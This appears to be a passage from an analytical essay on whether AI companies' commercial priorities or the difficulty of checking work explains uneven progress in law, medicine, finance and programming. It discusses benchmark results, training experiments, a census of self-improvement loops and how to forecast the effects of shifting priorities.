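Researchers also borrow datasets from other tasks. In the median computer vision task, 71.9% of dataset use involved data made for a different task, compared with 27.4% in the median language task. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images tested their systems on data designed for that purpose. What researchers study can therefore depend on what others collected years earlier. In face recognition, companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight most used datasets. Koch and colleagues didn't test whether the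 institutions behind popular datasets change what other researchers study. There can also be good reasons for concentrating on a few datasets, since researchers need shared tests to compare results.

Hooker makes a similar argument about chips. She calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have paying customers. Capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips specialised for standard neural networks. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

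*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to current language models, warning that chips optimised for transformers, the standard design, could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage instead of writing it word by word. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that aren't widely available yet, which would also give manufacturers a market for them. Hardware therefore depends partly on what researchers and customers already favour.

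### Companies and the research agenda

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of companies' influence on AI research in a large online archive of papers. They used software to sort the words in AI papers' abstracts into several hundred topics, then measured how evenly papers were spread over the topics and how different the topics were from one another. By most of their measures, AI research became more diverse after 2012 but stopped diversifying around 2017.

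In repeated samples of 1,000 papers involving companies and 1,000 other papers, the company research was narrower on every measure. It concentrated on language, images, search, advertising and computing hardware, while universities did relatively more on medicine and the ethics of AI. This fits the demand explanation, since search and advertising were among the largest technology companies' main sources of income.

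Papers involving companies also received about twice as many citations, an average of 26.5 compared with 13.6. The difference was about as large after Klinger and colleagues controlled for each paper's topic, year and number of institutions. Companies may therefore have influenced what other researchers worked on. But Klinger and colleagues stress that the study is descriptive, and companies may simply have hired people who would have written influential papers anywhere. Some leading American universities, including Stanford and MIT, also had narrow research profiles.

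Published papers can be a poor guide to what companies work on. Klinger and colleagues found that universities published relatively more than companies on autonomous driving, even though companies were spending billions of dollars on it. If companies keep their most valuable applied work secret, a study of papers will miss some of their strongest priorities.

### From separate systems to one general model

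The older cases are easier to interpret than the case of language models because each field had its own systems. A better speech recogniser couldn't translate French, and cutting the translation budget didn't make speech recognition worse. Methods spread between fields, but researchers had to adapt them and train a new system each time. One general model now does programming, law and translation, so a field can improve even if nobody spends anything on it. Results from the older cases therefore probably overstate how much a field depends on its own funding today.

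Data that people created for other reasons is still useful for large language models. Public code with its tests is the nearest modern equivalent of the Canadian parliamentary records, because a repository's history often pairs a bug with its fix, much as those records pair a sentence with its translation. Tax advisers also produce such pairs, each made up of a client's records and a finished return, but they have to keep them confidential.

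The common-task method is harder to apply to professional work. DARPA could create a useful score for speech recognition because a transcript is mostly right or wrong, and BLEU worked for translation because good translations of a sentence usually share many words. But two good legal memos may share few words, and a memo that copies most of the wording of a good one can still give the wrong deadline.

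Funding is also harder to use now as a test of what causes progress. DARPA's decisions to stop and restart speech research were public, and the researchers didn't make them. At an AI company, the same managers choose the fields, pay for the work and see the unpublished results. If such a company stopped buying legal data, its next general model would probably still write better legal memos than the last one. To measure the data's effect, the company would have to train two versions of the same model, with and without it.

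## The 2025–2026 push into finance, law and medicine as a test

From mid-2025, AI companies turned to finance, law and medicine with new products and training data. A legal memo was as hard to check in 2026 as in 2024, so the push is the nearest thing to an experiment on developer priorities. If priorities explain most of the uneven progress, these fields should have improved faster than fields companies continued to ignore, and begun to catch up with programming. If ease of checking explains most of it, the extra effort should have achieved much less.

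### When priorities changed

Finance came first, with Anthropic launching Claude for Financial Services in July 2025. In October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. Anthropic added a life-sciences product the same month, and both companies launched health products in January 2026.

Law followed in May 2026, when Anthropic released more than 20 connectors linking Claude to software lawyers use, and 12 plugins for specific areas of legal practice, according to Above the Law's *Ironclad Founder Jason Boehmig Joins OpenAI*. Within a month OpenAI had hired Jason Boehmig, who co-founded the contract software company Ironclad, to lead its own legal business. Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder* reads the hire as a sign that OpenAI meant to compete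 directly for the legal market. On September 17, OpenAI launched a legal version of its best model, as reported in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026).

These dates are only a rough guide to when effort rose. Connectors and plugins don't change a model's weights, so they aren't evidence of extra legal training. Training with experts also started earlier. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the switch from cheap crowdsourced labelling to lawyers, doctors and bankers happened around the beginning of 2024. Scores from early 2025 are therefore an imperfect baseline.

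### The tests and their owners

| Test | What the model does | Who or what grades it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 pieces of work from 44 occupations | Experts, comparing it with a professional's work | OpenAI |
| HealthBench | Replies in 5,000 health conversations | A language model, using doctors' criteria | OpenAI |
| Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) | Legal work from a client's files, in 24 practice areas | Two or three language models, using lawyers' rubrics | Harvey |
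| APEX-Agents | Long projects in law, banking and consulting | A language model, using experts' rubrics | Mercor |

GDPval has the strongest grading. Epoch AI explains that an expert sees the task and two unlabelled results, one from the model and one from a human professional, and ranks them. HealthBench is much larger, with 48,562 criteria and 262 doctors involved, according to LLM Stats' *HealthBench*, but a model does the grading.

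All three owners have something to sell. Mercor is the only one whose main business is training data, and a low score on APEX-Agents gives AI companies a reason to buy some. Harvey sells legal AI, and it has also worked with Snorkel AI, another supplier of expert data, on a legal research test. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes how they built the test from problems that leading models could not solve. Choosing problems this way makes the first scores very low, so the next generation of models will probably look like a big advance even if developers gave legal research no special attention.

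### Scores before and after

LAB is the best-documented legal test. A task counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion in its rubric.

| Date | Who ran it | Best model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Harvey | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% |
| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis, version 1.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% |
| November 2026 | Vals AI, version 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% |
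| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% |

The figures come from Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), Artificial Analysis (2026), Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. The four runs are not directly comparable, despite the apparent steady rise, because they used different judges and software and Harvey corrected the tasks between versions. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could have met. Missing one criterion fails a task, so up to 17 of the 120 tasks had been impossible to pass.

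Comparisons within one version of LAB are safer. Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at 8.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, at 15.0%. Vals AI scored them at 7.1% and 16.3%. By either measure, legal performance roughly doubled in about two months. But LAB only began in May 2026, so it has no scores from the start of the push.

The all-or-nothing rule also makes late progress look sudden. Harvey's legal training tasks, which have the same structure as LAB's, average about 50 criteria. If a model met each criterion independently with probability *q*, it would pass a task with probability *q*^50. That is 0.5% when *q* is 90% and 13% when *q* is 96%. Gemini 4 Argon meets 96.3% of criteria, which would imply a pass rate of 15%. Its actual pass rate is higher, presumably because its misses are concentrated in the harder tasks. Even so, a small improvement in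 work quality can multiply the headline score.

In medicine, the largest measured gain came before the products. GPT-4o scored 32% on HealthBench and o3, from April 2025, scored 60%, according to LLM Stats' *HealthBench Consensus*. OpenAI now reports results on a different test, HealthBench Professional, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5% and GPT-6 Astra 63.4%. The two tests aren't comparable, so the similar scores don't mean that progress stopped. OpenAI must have been working with doctors for some time before it released HealthBench in May 2025, so part of the early gain could have come from a push that customers hadn't seen yet.

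The finance evidence is older. On Vals AI's test of financial analysis, Anthropic reported 44.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and 55.3% for Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The company launched its finance product between the two releases. But the same two models went from 42.2% to 61.4% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, which is a larger gain from a similar starting point. Anthropic was also investing in computer use, so this comparison doesn't show whether finance improved more than areas that received no such investment.

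GDPval's results cover all of its occupations together. The best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons when OpenAI released the test in September 2025, and in about 74% in later results. Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. The best rating was 1633 in February 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026), and Artificial Analysis had Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 by June. If the scale stayed the same, the newer model would win

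1 / (1 + 10^(−257/400)) ≈ 81%

of its comparisons with the older one. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the best rating in November was 1866. Models hadn't got worse. The new version fixes a different model at 1600, so ratings from the two versions can't be compared.

### What would have happened anyway

Models improved at nearly everything during these months, so a before-and-after comparison counts general progress as an effect of the push. The standard remedy is to subtract the improvement in a field without such a push.

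Suppose, as an invented example, that one scale measures progress in law and in hotel concierge work, which companies ignored throughout:

| | Year before the push | Year of the push |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 points | 14 points |
| Concierge work | 12 points | 16 points |

Someone who looks only at law's second year would credit the push with the full 14-point gain. Subtracting the 6 points law gained in the first year leaves 8. But concierge work also sped up, by a third, without any push. If law would have sped up by the same proportion, it would have gained 8 points anyway, and the push added 6. Comparing the two fields only in the second year makes the push seem to have failed, because law gained 2 points less than concierge work. But law was already improving more slowly before the push.

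Spillover can make the estimated effect of the push too small. For example, if training on contracts also improved the model's handling of hotel bookings, subtracting the concierge score removes part of the gain from the push.

GDPval would suit this method because its occupations include concierges, recreation workers and audio technicians as well as lawyers and nurses. The method would need results for each occupation from models released before and after the push. Fields close to law would be better controls, but fields that companies ignore also tend to lack tests. Mercor found that existing benchmarks barely cover legal secretaries and court clerks.

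OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra allow a crude comparison. The health score rose by 2.9 percentage points over the previous model, while the score for transcribing printed string quartets rose from 0.19 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hardly anyone pays an AI company to read string quartets, so the jump probably came from better vision in general. The two scales measure different things, and the doctors' criteria used for the health score may leave less room for improvement. Still, the health score rose only a little despite the push into medicine, while a skill with almost no customers improved greatly.

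Law offers a closer comparison, because OpenAI sells a general and a legal version of the same model. In Artificial Analysis's December figures, the general model rose from 8.6% to 15.0% between September and November, and the legal version scored 20.8%, a lead of about seven tasks out of 120. General progress accounted for slightly more than half of the total 12.2-point gain. Measured by criteria met, the scores were 90.6%, 93.8% and 94.4%, and general progress accounted for more than four fifths of the gain. The legal version also has its own index for searching legal sources, which may explain its lead without any extra training.

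OpenAI says it also gave its general model, GPT-6 Astra, "targeted training for professional environments". Some of what looks like general progress may therefore come from training aimed at the work of lawyers, bankers and other office workers.

General models have also done well against products built for one profession. Vals AI (2025) tested legal research before OpenAI and Anthropic launched their legal businesses. The AI products, which included ordinary ChatGPT, scored higher on average than a group of lawyers on 150 questions. Researchers at the hospital system NYU Langone found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialist clinical tools, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The models had probably seen medical exams in training, and OpenAI made one of the tests, HealthBench.

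The companies that pushed hardest into law don't lead Vals AI's results. Above the Law calls the legal industry a battleground for OpenAI and Anthropic, but models from Google and Meta rank highest, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed only 5.0% of the tasks. Google and Meta may have bought legal training data without announcing it, so the results are stronger evidence that product launches are a poor measure of effort than that effort doesn't improve performance.

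### One model with and without legal training

Harvey came close to running the experiment that would settle how much a model improves when it is trained for legal work. It trained Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on about 1,750 legal tasks to make a model called Tenet, using roughly 150 chips for two months.

Harvey reports that Tenet passed nearly twice as many LAB tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points, on tasks it had not trained on. Tenet also did substantially better on two legal tests from other companies, so it had learned more than how to satisfy Harvey's own rubrics. At $2,000 each, the price Foody gives as an example for legal tasks, 1,750 tasks would cost $3.5 million, a tiny amount for a large AI company. Harvey probably paid less, because some of its material was synthetic or public. Tenet's results are the best evidence that effort improves models in a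 field where checking is hard.

The gain was uneven. On a related test of contract work, Tenet gained 2 points, or one task out of 50. On the hardest questions in a test of professional reasoning, its score rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, which is within the margin of error. Harvey attributes the improvement on LAB to more detailed answers and better citations. Training seems to have made the model more thorough in long assignments without making it much better at difficult legal reasoning.

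The comparison is flawed because Harvey took Kimi K3's LAB score from Vals AI but ran Tenet itself, with one extra tool. Software alone can change a model's score a great deal. On the corporate law part of APEX-Agents, Kimi K3 scored 58.8% in Mercor's published results and 67.5% in Harvey's software, with no additional training.

Mercor ran a similar experiment with an older open-weight model, GLM 4.7. After the model trained on 1,800 tasks, using about $500,000 of computing power, its score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. That is about $280 per task, far less than the $2,400 that Mechanize estimated for software engineering, so training models on legal tasks need not be expensive. Foody presented the result to companies that might buy such training data.

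Yet Kimi K3 scored more than twice as high as the trained GLM 4.7 before Harvey had given K3 any legal training. Switching to a newer model therefore raised the score more than training the older one on 1,800 expert tasks. Moonshot, K3's developer, may have bought similar tasks, since Mercor sells the same ready-made datasets to several customers. If so, K3's lead would also be partly a result of effort on law.

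None of these experiments compares the gains from training on law with those from training on programming. To do that, someone would have to train one copy of Kimi K3 on legal tasks and another, with the same budget, on programming tasks.

### Paying for a grader

The test assumes that the push changed developers' priorities without making work in these fields easier to check. Rubrics partly weaken this assumption, because a company that pays lawyers to write them gains a way to check legal memos.

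In Foody's example, a task takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, or $1,500 before Mercor's margin. Much of the work goes into the rubric, because whoever writes it has to foresee several good ways to do the job and dozens of possible mistakes. Mercor then has a model attempt the task about ten times, scores the attempts, and checks whether the scores match a person's judgment. Models can help, but Foody says that a leading model asked to write criteria for its own mistakes might get half the criteria wrong, which makes the scores too noisy for training.

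Harvey also had to turn its rubrics into a useful reward. Instead of using LAB's all-or-nothing rule, it rewarded the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for a perfect result. It also re-examined groups of attempts with almost equal scores.

Legal work is therefore harder to verify than programming partly because of cost, which gives the demand explanation some support. But even an expensive legal rubric is a worse way to grade work than a good set of program tests.

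On LAB, a memo could meet every criterion and still contain invented facts, which Harvey's studies found were a main reason for lawyers to reject a piece of work. In version 1.1, Artificial Analysis added a check that compares each document with its sources and gives no credit for a task with a serious invention. Of the 15 highest-ranked entries, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets the most criteria (96.0%) but also invents the most, with 1.68 serious cases per task, and it passes 8.9% of tasks. A company that trained only on the criteria could have ended up with a model like this and thought it was the best model available for legal work.

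Grading can also fail for more mundane reasons. Vals AI found that the judges couldn't see tracked changes in Word files, so they couldn't tell what a model had inserted into a contract or deleted from it.

### A census of self-improvement

*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) surveys which fields have working self-improvement loops, in which an AI system examines its own failures, changes its data, tools or weights, and tries again. The census covers 45 systems and counts 55 loops across 22 fields. It places each field on one of five rungs, according to how a test of the field's practical work is graded.

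| Rung | How the work is checked | Fields | Loops | Average model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic tests or exact answers | 9 | 41 | 91.6% |
| 2 | Simulation | 2 | 10 | 55.0% |
| 3 | Reproducing a reported result | 2 | 2 | 58.6% |
| 4 | Instruments or physical trials | 3 | 1 | 32.6% |
| 5 | Expert judgement | 6 | 1 | 72.2% |

Fields where work is harder to check tend to have fewer loops, with a rank correlation of −0.75. Models' current ability predicts the number of loops less well. Models score higher on average in fields that need expert judgement, such as law, medicine and economics, than in fields on the three rungs above them in the table, but the expert-judgement fields have almost no loops. The only loop in law sorts cases by criminal charge, which a computer can check against an answer key.

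Among the 17 fields with an ability score, the correlation between loops and rung is −0.67 after controlling for ability. The correlation between loops and ability, after controlling for rung, is 0.45 and not statistically significant. Seventeen fields are too few to rule out that both rung and ability matter. Four of the five ability scores on rung 5 are old exam results from GPT-4o. Newer models would do better, which would make ability an even less likely reason for the missing loops, but a multiple-choice exam is weak evidence of whether a model can treat a patient.

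The census counts against a simple version of the demand explanation. It lists 15 loops in competitive programming and olympiad mathematics, which have few customers, and one in law and medicine combined, which have plenty. However, researchers who publish self-improving systems may choose fields that are convenient to test, as they do with benchmarks. Tan and colleagues also left out ordinary training methods, so the census would miss a project like Tenet. It shows where systems improve themselves, which is a narrower question than where companies can improve them by paying experts.

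### Test scores and real use

Supporters of the demand explanation can point out that the push worked. Harvey nearly doubled a model's legal score with a small budget, and the best models now meet about 95% of lawyers' criteria. On this view, law lagged because companies had neglected it, and the gap will close as they spend more.

On the rival reading, companies mostly bought progress on the specific items in their grading rubrics. After more than a year of expert data, the best model still fails about three quarters of LAB's tasks, while the same general models get nearly full marks on the hardest mathematics tests. Most of the gains in law seem to have come with better general models, though how those models were trained is secret. The scores are compatible with both readings, but the evidence so far fits the rival one somewhat better. Effort clearly helps in these fields, but nobody has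 shown that it helps as much as it did in programming.

Test scores may also exaggerate how useful the models are. In a randomised trial, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to judge medical scenarios. Language models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. The people consulting models often left out important details or misunderstood the answers. The models dated from 2024, so newer ones may ask better questions.

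Results are better when a professional is in charge. OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health studied 39,849 patient visits in 2025 and found that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Whether patients reported feeling better didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Doctors evidently find AI useful anyway. EMARKETER cites a March 2026 survey in which 74% of American physicians used it every day.

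Lawyers can benefit in the same way. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) argues that legal agents are already very useful if an experienced lawyer supervises them, and that they don't need to reach 99.9%. But supervision is expensive because a lawyer has to read each draft, whereas a programmer can run tests and discard the failures. Astra for Law costs $7.33 per LAB task and passes about one in five. If a lawyer charging $400 an hour spent an hour on each draft, the reading would cost $2,000 for every draft that needed no correction, compared with about $37 for producing all five.

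Much professional work also requires working with other people. Foody says most people he asks estimate that 60 or 70% of their tasks do, and he guesses that about 1% of AI tests measure this ability. A model could write a memo that meets every criterion and still be unable to find out from a nervous client what happened.

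## Forecasting from a change in commercial priorities

Progress is easy to explain after it has happened. Someone who thinks that priorities drive AI progress should be able to predict, when a company changes its priorities, what will improve, by how much and by when.

### Early signs and delays

The best early signs are changes that require a company to give something up, as when it moves chips from one project to another and loses results it could have had. Buying training tasks costs money, but outsiders usually learn about it too late. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) reports that Google had a budget of at least $100 million in 2025 for exam-style science questions from Mercor, Surge AI and Handshake, but the report was published five months after Gemini 3 Pro came out.

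Job postings are an earlier sign of a change in priorities. Barber and Denain cite postings by Anthropic and xAI as evidence that these companies build their own training environments. They also think partnerships with software companies, such as Anthropic's with the biology software firm Benchling, probably involve help with training tasks. Product launches are the easiest sign to see, but the push into law showed that they are a poor guide to a developer's effort.

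The delay depends on which stage of training the company changes. Heath's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on March 24, 2026, that it had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud. OpenAI released the model as GPT-5.5 on April 23, so a change made after pretraining can reach customers within weeks. New tasks take longer because experts have to write and check them. If Google's 2025 purchases helped Gemini 3 Pro, which came out that November, the delay was less than eleven months. For work done at a computer, three to twelve months is a reasonable guess.

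Kan and colleagues credit Google's purchases for Gemini 3 Pro's large gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions. A company that buys practice questions for an exam will probably do better on that exam, so a useful forecast should name a second test in the same field, preferably one the company hasn't prepared for.

### A worked example

Suppose a company quadruples its effort on tax, which is two doublings, and keeps its effort on insurance claims the same. Its models pass 20% of the tasks on a test in each field. Both scores have been rising by 0.1 log-odds a month, and earlier experiments suggest that each doubling of effort adds 0.3 log-odds to the tax score. The forecast covers the next twelve months, long enough for the company to release a model with the new training.

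| | Log-odds | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tax today | −1.39 | 20% |
| After a year of general progress | −1.39 + 1.2 = −0.19 | 45% |
| After a year of general progress and the push | −0.19 + 0.6 = 0.41 | 60% |

The forecast should be that tax will gain 0.6 log-odds more than insurance claims, and the forecaster could agree in advance that an extra gain below 0.3 counts as a failure. Forecasting only that tax will reach 60% would be a mistake, because tax would also reach 60% without any push if general progress sped up and insurance claims gained 1.8 log-odds instead of 1.2.

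The tests also need enough tasks for a wrong forecast to be detectable. With 50 tasks in each, as in Surge AI's tax test, the standard error of the extra gain would be about 0.64, which is larger than the predicted effect. With 1,000 tasks in each, it would be about 0.14.

If the extra gain doesn't appear, tax may be harder to train on than the forecaster thought, or the company may never have quadrupled its effort. The forecast should therefore be conditional on the increase in effort, and someone should check later whether it happened. Making the same forecast for programming would help test whether priorities explain most of the uneven progress. If they do, two doublings of effort should help tax about as much as they help programming.

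### Two predictions from early 2026

In early 2026, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics "might be shrinking" as a focus of training, and a founder predicted that office workflows would "explode this year". Both were talking about what AI companies would buy, so their comments don't by themselves show that AI would improve faster at office work than at mathematics.

That conclusion would have been badly wrong, because models went on to solve nearly all of FrontierMath and several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. No published figures show that purchases of mathematics tasks fell, but if they did, the fall was a poor guide to progress.

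The prediction about office work did better. OpenAI gave Codex the ability to operate a computer in April and added plugins for particular white-collar jobs in June, by which time about 20% of Codex users weren't developers, according to 虎嗅网. Mercor's purchase of Deeptune, which copies business software, also fits the prediction. The founder was probably right about effort. Scores in law rose too, but nobody has yet shown that AI improved at office work faster than it would have through general progress.

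### OpenAI's retreat from video

OpenAI made a much clearer change when it gave up its video generator, Sora. It had launched the Sora 2 model and an app in September 2025. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen by 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app and API, saying it wanted to narrow its focus and use of computing power. Sora's researchers moved to simulating the physical world for robotics.

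*The Information* reported that OpenAI employees had complained about Sora's use of computing power while the company faced competition from Anthropic and Google. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI had moved Sora's computing power to Spud, for use in coding and business products, before the announcement. It also cancelled plans to train another video model.

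Forecasters had mixed evidence about OpenAI's priorities. In December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that taking computing power from researchers so that users could generate images had meant "sacrificing the future for the present", as quoted in Inc.'s *OpenAI just killed Sora and it's all Anthropic's fault*. But that month Disney also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license its characters to Sora, which suggested that video would get more effort. Even Disney had no warning of the shutdown. Its staff were working with OpenAI on a Sora project the evening before OpenAI announced it, and they heard the news 30 minutes after the meeting, according to Reuters' *OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora* (2026).

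OpenAI's video models did fall behind. Early in 2026, Sora 2 Pro was rated 1,369 on LM Arena, where people compare two videos without knowing which model made them, two points below Google's Veo 3.1, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. By spring, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had a preliminary rating of 1,460 there, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. If Sora's rating hadn't changed, Seedance would have won about 63% of comparisons between them. By August, five of the top six models on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* had come out since May, and none was OpenAI's.

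This result is less informative than it looks, because a model that nobody works on will eventually fall behind. Sora was also a separate model, so it couldn't benefit from progress in OpenAI's language models as legal work can. Seedance 2.0 came out in the same month as the closure, so ByteDance developed it while OpenAI was still competing. Sora may already have been behind before the closure. Sora 2 Pro was fourth in CodeSOTA's *AI Video Generation Arena* (2026) in March, but only 19th on an Artificial Analysis ranking around the time of the closure. Falling behind could therefore have been a reason OpenAI left video as well as a result of leaving.

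### Did OpenAI's coding catch up?

OpenAI's coding models caught up with Anthropic's in April, but Anthropic was ahead again in June with Claude Fable 5. Kan and colleagues thought OpenAI's coding models were not world class by most measures from November 2025 until GPT-5.5, which they placed at the frontier. They relied mostly on the experience of their own engineers, who had used Claude almost exclusively but now switched between it and OpenAI's models.

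Codex also gained users quickly without overtaking Claude Code. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers.

| Share of developers using it at work | January 2026 | May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |

Claude Code went from having six times as many users as Codex to having about two and a half times as many, although the gap in percentage points grew. Codex continued to grow faster over the summer. 虎嗅网 cites estimates that Codex grew by 20.8% in the four weeks to August 10, compared with 5.2% for Claude Code.

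The computing power that OpenAI took from Sora can explain only a little of this catch-up. OpenAI had finished pretraining Spud by the time it announced Sora's closure, and the catch-up had begun in February, when GPT-5.3 Codex beat Claude Opus 4.6 on major coding tests. The extra chips could have helped with the last weeks of RL training. But *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* describes them as running the new model, and serving a model to customers doesn't improve its weights.

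The amount of money also seems too small to explain the improvement in coding. Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is about 2% of the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026. Suppose coding was getting a tenth of that budget, or $1.9 billion. Adding all $365 million would have increased it by 19%, about a quarter of a doubling on a log scale. The saving on computing was larger than the loss, because revenue had covered some of Sora's costs and OpenAI also avoided the cost of training its successor. Even so, the closure is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than an explanation of how its coding improved.

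Sora may provide another test. In October, The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up that makes AI video for film-makers. Its founders include Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora. OpenAI would receive shares in the start-up, but they hadn't settled whether the deal would include the model's weights, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). If the deal goes ahead and includes the weights, a neglected model will get a new owner whose customers all want video. Researchers could then measure how far it catches up with rivals.

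### Do products on sale predict technical advances?

If markets drive technology, the products on sale might show where the next advance will come. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) tested this idea on electronic components, not AI. It tracked 204 capabilities, such as memory chip speed, using about 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues.

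For each capability, the researchers defined the frontier as the best level reached so far by the top 1% of any year's products. They counted a rise of more than about 26% between observations as an advance. They trained two statistical models to predict which capabilities would advance in a given year, using only data from earlier years. One model used four facts about the frontier's history, such as how recently it had moved. The other used those four plus 20 facts about the products on sale, including how many there were, how their specifications were changing and how strongly manufacturers competed.

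M'Hamdi and Jeong scored the models by how often they gave a higher probability to a capability that advanced than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Adding the product information lowered the score by an average of 0.042 (95% interval 0.015 to 0.074) and lowered it in 15 of 19 test years. The larger model was also overconfident. It gave 40 cases a 30 to 40% chance of an advance, but only 10% of them advanced.

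Much of the loss came from a few bad years. In 2009 only four capabilities advanced, and the larger model ranked all four badly. Without the two worst years, the average loss was 0.024. Small samples and missing data may also have hurt the larger model, which had more variables to fit.

The study has no data on prices or sales, so it doesn't refute the demand explanation. A crowded catalogue could mean that customers badly want a better component or that they are happy with the existing ones. But the study does give forecasters a reason to be wary of counting products and competitors, as people do when they treat a series of legal AI launches as a sign that legal AI is about to improve.

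A forecast that covers several months is safer than one for a single month. Across 29 capabilities that M'Hamdi and Jeong chose by hand, 49 of 63 bursts of progress lasted only one observed year. AI abilities also tend to jump when a company releases a new model, so a forecast for a single month could fail because a release was two weeks late.

### What could change priorities next

Public shareholders may make AI companies less willing to fund unprofitable projects. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares when it closed Sora, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just killed Sora as company readies IPO and new 'Spud' model*. Research mathematics, which brings prestige but few customers, could be the next to lose funding and chips. However, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that using models to build better models is central to its business, so its shareholders may accept research that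 has no customers yet. Published accounts will help forecasters only if companies start to report spending by field.

Business customers could also take over some of the training. According to 茄子, Mercor expects to earn more from AI start-ups and large companies in other industries than from foundation model companies by 2028. It expects the model companies' share of its revenue to fall from about 91% to below a third by 2030. Mercor's fundraising documents list Citi, the investment firm Blue Owl and the finance software company Ramp as customers.

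These projections are ambitious, and Mercor made them to attract investors. For Mercor's other customers to make up two thirds of its revenue, they would have to spend about 20 times as much as they do now if the model companies' spending stayed flat, and 40 times as much if it doubled. But if the projections are roughly right, banks and law firms will decide how much effort goes into finance and law. Their private models could improve quickly while public tests of general models show little change.

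AI could also make training tasks much cheaper. Suppose a task that costs $2,000 today falls to $20. A company could then cut its task budget by 90% and still get ten times as many tasks. A forecaster who saw only the budget would predict slower progress, even though the model would have more tasks to practice on. The computing power used for training in each field would be a better indicator, because the company still has to pay for the model's attempts.

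Mercor's forecasts may be a sign of such a change. It expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030, so payments to experts and other direct costs would fall from 67 to 44 cents per dollar of revenue. Mercor could achieve this by using AI for more of the work or by charging more.

Cheap tasks are not always useful. One researcher told Barber and Denain that people often use AI to make buggy copies of websites that are worthless for training. Programming and mathematics will probably benefit from cheap tasks first, because a computer can discard many of the bad ones, while it may take a lawyer to spot a flawed legal rubric. If AI wrote better rubrics, legal scores could rise even as spending on lawyers fell. If companies cut that spending and legal progress slowed relative to other office work, the cheap tasks were probably a poor substitute for the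 lawyers.
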